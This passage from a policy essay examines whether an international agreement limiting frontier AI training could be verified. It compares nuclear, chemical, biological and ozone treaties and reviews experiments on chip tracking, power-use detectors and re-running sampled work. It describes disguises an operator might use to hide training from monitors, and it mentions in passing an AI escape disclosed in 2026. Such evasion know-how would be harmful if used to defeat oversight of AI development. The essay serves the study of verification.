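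The IAEA took much longer than five years to develop. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, the NPT took effect 17 years later, and the Additional Protocol followed 27 years after that. Supporters of an AI agency can answer that a crisis would speed up its development, and Baker and colleagues cite the international responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments could also start with a weaker agency, as they did with the IAEA, but the IAEA got its strongest powers only after Iraq had deceived it.

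### Copies, companies and great powers

One objection is that people can copy software. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket drive. The usual reply is that an agency should count chips instead of models, because training a frontier model or serving millions of users takes many chips. This works fairly well for training. But 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold that trillion-parameter model, and even the very strict MIRI draft would allow more chips than that outside monitored facilities. An agency could perhaps limit the creation of dangerous models, but it could do little about one that had already leaked.

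The second objection, that private companies lead in AI, need not rule out inspections. Governments can oblige companies to admit inspectors, as with the factory monitors under the INF Treaty, and companies already run many of the civil nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. Commercial secrets need not prevent inspections either. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology and the IAEA agreed on short-notice visits inside enrichment plants, with rules to protect the designs. Protecting secrets would be harder in AI inspections, because someone could carry them out of the building in a pocket, but the legal arrangement would be familiar.

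The objection that the treaty's inspection rules favour great powers is much harder to answer. The five recognised nuclear powers have opened some civil sites to the IAEA, but they choose which ones and can withdraw them, and their weapons programmes are exempt. Nearly all frontier AI development takes place in two of those countries, the United States and China. An AI agency with the IAEA's rules could inspect a data centre in Brazil but would have no right to enter the American and Chinese data centres where frontier models are developed.

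Smaller countries would also remember how the nuclear bargain turned out. Nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that after the Security Council met on Iran in October 2026, Iran's representative complained of a "double standard" that shielded the countries that had attacked it. Iran has its own reasons to complain, but countries with clean records have made similar complaints about disarmament for decades. If governments were asked to give up frontier AI in return for another promise without a deadline, many would probably want guaranteed access to chips and models instead.

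Supporters can reply that an AI treaty could drop the NPT's exemption for nuclear-weapon states and apply the same rules to everyone. The United States and China would then have to let an international agency inspect their most valuable AI projects, which they have never allowed for their nuclear weapons. A more realistic plan is for the two countries to inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did, and to let an agency inspect everyone else. Both would have reason to support that agency, because neither would want to hold back while a third country caught up. But the agency could only support a deal between the two countries, so they would have to reach one first.

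## Other weapons treaties and statistics across many treaties

Comparing the bans on biological and chemical weapons gives a rough test of how much inspectors matter. Nearly every country has joined both, and each prohibits a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical ban has an inspection body.

### The biological ban

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes, but they may work with the same agents for medicine and defence. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

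The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and broke it from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked secretly on weapons. At its height the programme, together with military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation three years later.

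Detection therefore took about 16 years, even though the programme had caused deaths in a large city after six. None of its tens of thousands of employees blew the whistle early, and AI agreements that rely on staff to report violations could fail in the same way. Baker and colleagues include such reporting among their verification methods, but say its effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An AI company's staff can probably speak out more easily than Soviet scientists could, but that may not be true of staff on a secret state project.

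In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets, and the talks collapsed. Daley adds that governments were also arguing about export controls, but verification was a real technical problem. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may also learn how a company makes its vaccine.

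Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022. By the end of a session in August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because every member must accept the whole text and, on verification, the draft would mainly create another group to discuss it. American delegates raised questions about making any arrangement legally binding, although President Trump had told the UN a year earlier that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11.

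### The chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors checked the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in July 2023. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. The convention sorts chemicals by danger and civil use, so the strictest rules apply to chemicals that industry hardly needs.

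Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The inspected country must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what they see.

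No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Britain did not do so even in 2018, when it accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent to poison a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury. A country that demands an inspection might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if the other side cleaned up the site in time, and could expect a challenge in return. The right may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can show that it has. An AI agreement with a similar right could have the same trouble, and 108 hours is ample time to delete a model. Frequent random visits would avoid the need for an accusation, if both sides accepted the intrusion.

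### What inspectors achieved in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped broker a deal, and Syria joined the chemical weapons ban that autumn. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had shipped them all out of the country by June 2014, even though it was fighting a civil war and inspectors had to cross front lines to reach some of the sites. The threat of force probably explains why Syria agreed, and the inspectors verified that the chemicals were destroyed.

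But the OPCW found gaps in Syria's declaration, which the government amended at least 17 times. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of that investigation's mandate. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the OPCW found the Syrian air force responsible. Syria needed chlorine to clean drinking water, so taking it away was never realistic. The convention bans using chlorine as a weapon but not owning it.

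In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a small penalty for gassing civilians. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 additional sites might have been connected with the programme. Inspectors had removed most of the known arsenal but had not found the rest. For AI, partial success could be worth less. Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals prevents many attacks even if some remain, whereas one hidden copy of a dangerous model is as capable as the copies inspectors deleted.

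### Why some technologies are easier to control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute part of the difference between weapons bans to two properties of the technology. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how a country develops it, where the country deploys it, and how fast the country could convert civil equipment to military use. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, the parties need closer monitoring to detect violations.

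Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use a technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one weapon are likely to see other military systems or trade secrets, so governments are less willing to let them in. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which helps explain why countries accepted inspectors there.

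Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell military from civil | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements face few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
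| Hard to tell military from civil | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are often possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements emerged. |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the last group, and it has no inspectors. Chemical technology fits its category less well, because chemical weapons have few military uses but chemicals are used throughout industry, so chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections.

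A technology can become easier to control over time, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

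Anti-satellite weapons have been hard to limit, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to restrict the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

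This is a useful account of where inspections become difficult, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 29 cases. Only two cases are in the most favourable group, and both involve American and Soviet agreements of the late 1960s and 1970s, when the two governments had other reasons to cooperate. Vaynman and Volpe also did the classification of technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

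### Placing chips, models and algorithms

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the worst group, where they think the obstacles to arms control are insurmountable. Their forecast is convincing for limits on military AI, because the same model can summarise contracts or intelligence reports, and inspectors may not be able to tell from its code which it is used for. The declare-and-hold agreement would limit large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to separate military from civil use. They would have to tell declared large runs from undeclared ones, and chips, models and algorithms differ in how much they would help inspectors do this.

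| | Can outsiders tell permitted from prohibited activity? | How deeply is it built into the economy and armed forces? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Partly. A large cluster is visible, but its work is not. | Deeply, though frontier training uses relatively few sites. |
| Models | Rarely, without access to the model. | Very deeply, and more so each year. |
| Algorithms | Hardly at all. | Very deeply, since one improvement can help many systems. |

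Chips are the best target for inspection because a frontier training run needs so many of them in one place or on one network. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so most businesses and researchers would not be inspected. Inspectors might still see a cluster's other work, but developers could reduce this risk by training frontier models in separate buildings, much as the move to silos separated missiles from space rockets. That would be expensive because companies like to switch chips between training and serving customers.

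A finished model is a file, and someone has to run it to learn what it can do. Tests could reveal dangerous capabilities, but thorough ones need access that developers are reluctant to give. Algorithms are even harder to regulate, because a researcher can carry a better training method in their head and a rule against it would have to cover ordinary research. Limits on chips therefore look more practical than limits on models or algorithms.

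Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing such technologies should restrict behaviour instead of possession. A ban on using AI to attack power grids, for instance, would need no inspection of data centres. They acknowledge that the other side can then respond only after the damage is done. Such restrictions would suit cyberattacks between governments better than a training run that might give one country a permanent lead.

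### What 224 studies found

Case studies leave open how often treaties work in general. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of statistical studies on the question. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out the plan for the review, which covered ten research databases as well as dissertations. "Social determinants" included armed conflict, trade and the environment, so the review reached far beyond health. To qualify, a study had to quantify an international law's effect on countries. Pairs of reviewers screened the studies independently and assessed their risk of bias. They expected no randomised trials, since nobody can randomly assign treaties to countries.

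Poirier told Nautilus that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 suitable studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

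In those five fields, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. The review counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because members gain from continued trade and can retaliate on their own.

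The finding on transparency is discouraging for AI verification, but it is probably weak evidence about inspectors in data centres, because transparency in many human rights and environmental treaties mostly means that governments write reports about themselves. The review also covered only treaties with more than two members, which leaves out SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START, the agreements most like a deal between Washington and Beijing. Poirier says that treaties with fewer than about five members tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for a bilateral deal.

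To combine studies on subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has the same Z-statistic as an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, although the first effect is ten times larger. The combined figures are therefore better evidence of whether treaties have any effect than of how large it is. In fields with few good studies, researchers may also have failed to detect a real effect.

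The review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. The convention probably caused little of this. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it, so researchers have almost no countries for comparison. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* warns that standards for reporting abuses have changed over time, which biases the data. If monitors look harder, a country can appear to get worse while its behaviour stays the same. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites an earlier analysis that found a small improvement in measles vaccination.

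### Help or punishment

The review's support for enforcement bears on an older argument. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate terms that suit them, officials follow established rules by habit, and reconsidering every obligation each day would waste time. When a state falls short, it is often because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or skill, or circumstances have changed beyond its control. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, so they favour clearer rules, technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more transparency.

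Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove with statistics the assumption that states generally comply with treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. They also point out that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. AI developers could likewise obey a training limit that was set too high to prevent a disaster.

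Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but explain it differently. Governments choose what they sign, and most treaties require only small changes from what members would have done anyway, so the temptation to cheat is small and enforcement seems unnecessary. The paper compares treaties to school orchestras that still make few mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals, but may have switched to easier music.

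They measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value the next period at 95 percent of the present one. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model, but the general point that deeper agreements need stronger punishments is persuasive.

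A freeze that stopped a developer with a three-month lead would be very deep by this measure, so the high compliance that Chayes and Chayes describe is weak evidence that anyone would comply with such a freeze. Their advice is still useful for unintended violations, such as a miscounted training run or an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Treating an accident as deliberate cheating could destroy an agreement that both sides wanted to keep. But clearer rules and technical help would not restrain a government that had decided to win the race.

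### How the ozone treaty paid countries to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined help with penalties to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were used mostly in refrigerators and aerosols. Members agreed to stop trading them with countries outside the treaty. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional costs of switching to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, which is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

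The trade ban made joining more attractive as membership grew, so once enough large economies had signed, the rest had a selfish reason to follow. Suppose joining costs a country 6 units, and staying out costs it 10 units multiplied by members' share of world trade. If members account for 40 percent of trade, staying out costs 4 units and the country refuses to join. At 70 percent, staying out costs 7 units and the country joins.

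The protocol's members also dealt with a serious violation by a major country, Russia, which said in the mid-1990s that it could not stop producing the banned chemicals on time. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and international donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. Chayes and Chayes could cite the money as support for their view, and Downs and colleagues could cite the restrictions, but it seems likely that Russia needed both.

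Scientists later discovered another violation without inspections. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

AI development releases no gas that sensors in another country could detect. The stakes also differed. American officials had calculated that cutting these chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, and chemical companies could sell the substitutes. A frontier developer has no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model. The incentives could still partly carry over, particularly for countries that want chips and access to models and have little chance of leading the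 race. A country that expects to lead would need much stronger incentives.

### How selection distorts the comparisons

Governments do not add inspectors and penalties to treaties at random. Suppose they comply with 95 percent of easy treaties with or without enforcement, but with only 40 percent of hard treaties without enforcement and 70 percent with it. If negotiators add enforcement only to the hard treaties, a researcher will find 95 percent compliance without enforcement and 70 percent with it. Enforcement will look harmful even though it raised compliance with the hard treaties by 30 percentage points.

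Enforcement can also look effective when it does nothing, if only governments that already plan to comply accept penalties. The review's result could therefore understate or overstate the effect of enforcement. Researchers try to correct for such differences between governments, but they disagree about how. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued that most countries accepting an International Monetary Fund commitment to free currency payments would have behaved that way regardless. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can attract willing countries and still change their behaviour, and disputes von Stein's statistical method.

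The bans on biological and chemical weapons have the same problem. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the United States gave up little by joining a treaty without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, which held most of the world's chemical weapons, agreed in 1990 to destroy the bulk of their stockpiles, three years before the chemical ban opened for signature. Syria had used its chemical weapons in war, while most governments had come to doubt that biological weapons were very useful. A count of attacks since 1997 would make the treaty without inspectors look better, but the difference reflects the weapons themselves more than the effect of inspections.

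Records of compliance also leave out agreements that governments never made, such as the missile freeze of 1964, the anti-satellite ban and the biological protocol of 2001. Disputes over access stopped all three, and these are the disputes most likely to recur in talks on AI.

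## Tests of whether AI development can be monitored

Inspectors checking the declare-and-hold agreement would have to find out where each side's advanced chips are, what those chips are running, and whether the training run a developer carried out matches the one it declared. To check the promise to hold a model until it passes its tests, they would also need to know that the model they are testing came from the declared run and that nobody is already using it to build a successor.

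Baker and colleagues divide the task similarly. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the data and code its developer named, and that it has the properties the developer claims. They must also account for all other work in known data centres and rule out hidden ones, because a developer could keep perfect records at one data centre and do the real run in another.

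### How long a large run takes

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for auditing the customers of cloud companies, which works equally well for a training run:

training compute = peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time × number of chips.

The earlier calculations used a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100 chip, which already accounts for utilisation. Suppose the agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the level above which President Biden's executive order briefly required American developers to report their training runs. 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so they would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

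| Chips working together | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Approximate power demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The largest site in the table uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellite images would probably reveal it during construction, long before training began. A 14-megawatt site, however, looks much like an ordinary commercial data centre.

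The runs that are easiest to detect therefore leave the least time to respond. Inspectors who discovered the 100,000-chip run after two weeks would have about two weeks before it finished. If they discovered the 10,000-chip run equally early, they would have nine months, but they would be much less likely to notice it. In an open race, a secret run of 290 days would often produce a model that was already out of date, since the leading developers are only three to eight months apart. Under an agreement, the violator could take that long without falling behind, because its rivals would not be advancing.

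A violator could also spread its chips over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty of them would match a 100,000-chip cluster if the links between them did not slow the run, and each would draw only 7 megawatts. Compliant developers will mostly prefer a few big sites, but a government breaking a treaty would not, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research includes a separate study of how much such distributed training threatens limits on computing and what could be done about it.

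### Keeping track of chips

Because secret data centres may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors could begin with existing methods. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

Timing a chip's replies to messages could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers narrow the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anybody who extracts the key can fake the location. Existing chips might need an extra processor to support this method.

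Both methods depend on a correct initial count of chips. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days if they all worked together, so the count would be of little use unless China found and declared most of them.

Inspectors would also need a reason to visit a particular site. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, proposes routine visits to the largest facilities and further inspections that start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing. No government would then have to accuse another, a requirement that has kept challenge inspections under the chemical weapons ban from ever taking place. The idea is sensible if the monitoring is accurate, but frequent false alarms would send inspectors to sensitive sites for no reason, and governments would soon want to require an accusation again.

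### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They want inspectors to use several at once, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Some features are on sale, but need more research before rival states could rely on them |
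| Network taps | Devices intercept the data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | Designs and early pilots |
| Analogue sensors | Meters outside the chips measure power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of the work | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start now, with unknown effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now, with unknown effectiveness |
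| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had an independent 40 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 95 percent of the time. But meters and taps at declared sites record nothing about an undeclared data centre, and the registry does not cover chips that were never entered in it. Only the last three layers may work against a hidden site, which would reduce the chance to 78 percent. The chance would fall further if a government limited the project to a few loyal people, since that would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

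*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's Confidential Computing the most relevant feature already in chips. It creates a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A developer could use one to prove what it ran without revealing the model, though the paper classes this use as still needing research and development. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) doubts whether the security assumptions are acceptable. These environments mostly protect customers from a careless or prying cloud company. An arms control inspector would need them to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory, and a Chinese developer would have to trust an American manufacturer.

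Network taps avoid some of this, because the two sides could build and examine the devices together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster, though it covers only known data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure that prevents violations instead of recording them. Chips would be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside, enough to send text to customers but too slow to share the updates that training requires. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code, which makes it one of the more attractive ideas for a site that is supposed to serve finished models.

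Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. They also pointed out that access can replace technology, since an inspector who can walk around a data centre needs fewer sophisticated sensors. Shih and colleagues sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types. They too find that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more testing. Two years of work have produced more prototypes, but the overall judgement has not changed much.

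### What power use gives away

The most informative experiments so far measure the electric current a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software used only the current to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The chip's own software also reports its power use, but the operator controls that software and could falsify its reports.

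Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways a cheating operator might disguise training as inference. They tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the hardest. An extra rule raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule knowing that disguise, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

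Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so nobody had to guess in advance how an operator might cheat. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

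The result is impressive, but the detector's reliance on clean recordings of the permitted work is a serious weakness. If the operator contaminates them, the detector can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can check for contamination by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind. The experiment also did not include an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector, as a government surely would.

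One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips, each with its own detector, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once, but neither experiment involved more than one chip. Both used hardware hosted by Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification equipment. Kulp also helped write the six-layer proposal. The researchers have published their recordings, so outsiders can at least try to break the detectors.

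Inspectors are more likely to get one meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. When chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Using five minutes of data at two readings a second, the detector identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

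Of the eight disguises tested, only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. With that much extra computing, the 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors much more time. However, other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector, and the results come from a simulation rather than a working data centre.

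These detectors would suit a site that has promised to do no training. The declare-and-hold agreement allows training below a threshold, so its inspectors also need to know how much computing took place, and power draw is a poor measure of that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of arithmetic. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the upper limit was 116 percent, which can exceed 100 because the chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41 percent. With inspectors also able to re-run the declared work and impose the study's strictest conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

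If the 5.9 percent figure carried over to a site with 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days without using more electricity than its declared work could explain. At that rate, it could break the limit almost twice a year.

### Re-running samples of the work

A more precise method is to repeat some of the work and see whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps record what goes in and out of the developer's machines. Inspectors receive only hashes, which are short codes that change completely if anyone alters the underlying data. They choose random samples of the work, and a sealed computer repeats them and compares the results with the hashes. The developer cannot falsify the record afterwards because it would no longer match the hashes.

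Inspectors can re-run a random sample of the declared pieces instead of the whole run. If 1 percent of the pieces are false, re-running 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. For a run recorded in 100,000 pieces, that is 0.3 percent of the work.

An honest re-run may still differ slightly from the original, because chips round numbers and order their calculations in different ways. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method for deciding whether a difference is ordinary numerical noise or a sign that the operator used another model or other settings. The method works on inference, so it could help inspectors check that a company's answers came from an approved model and not from one it had agreed to hold back.

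Someone also has to own the sealed computer. It would handle parts of the developer's most valuable model, so the developer must be sure that nothing leaks, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the comparison. Harack and colleagues suggest specialised verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have examined. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Such computing is probably the most important thing still missing, since most methods that reveal little to inspectors depend on it.

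Two companies are trying to build working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but reports no results. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is fitting two servers, with 16 H100s between them, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The system is meant to verify where the computing happens, what jobs the chips do and which model they have loaded.

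The institute will attack Lucid's system using its own test plan, which Lucid will not see in advance, and the two have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. Lucid's targets include estimating computing from power use to within 10 percent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The project should take 18 months. The 10 percent target would be good progress for a pilot but too loose for a treaty, because 10 percent of a year's work on 100,000 chips is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the whole threshold.

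Both companies have an interest in selling verification equipment, so their confidence that it will work deserves less weight than the gaps they admit. Lucid writes that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot check computing on machines without its equipment. It also cites a status report in which Amodo says that work on securing the re-running servers is not on track and that nobody has begun attacking such a system to find its weaknesses.

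### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that even if all this equipment worked, it could leave the two governments further from a deal. The argument starts from Coe and Vaynman's finding that access that reassures one side exposes the other. AI makes this worse because software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find other things there. A series of routine compliance reports may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of idle and broken chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could keep the data to analyse again years later with better AI.

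The building-level power meter is a good example. The recording that proves a site is training a model also shows a rival when the run began, stalled and finished. A developer that expects this will offer less data. In the loop Daley describes, this creates doubt, which leads to stricter demands and renewed fear of spying. Each improvement in the sensors can restart the loop.

False alarms would contribute to the same process. In the day-long simulations, the building-level detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of cases. At that rate, monitoring 100 sites with one verdict per site each day would produce a false accusation about every ten days. Even if engineers found that acceptable, each false accusation would give a senator or Politburo member who opposes the agreement something new to complain about.

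The usual reply is that inspectors do not need to see the data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. For instance, the power meter could feed a sealed device that reports only whether it detected training that day. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment reads the developer's code and answers inspectors' true-or-false questions. A limit on the number of questions keeps the information leaked to about 80 bits per session.

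A large model takes up trillions of bits, so nobody could steal one this way. But the answers to 80 well-chosen questions are enough to reveal how many chips a country has and roughly what its armed forces use them for. The two sides would have to agree on which questions to ask as well as how many, and both would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without showing the model or the data. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs could work for frontier training. They point out that limits on training compute now rely on developers' own reports because nobody yet has a technical means of verifying training.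 Even a perfect proof about one run could not rule out another run elsewhere.

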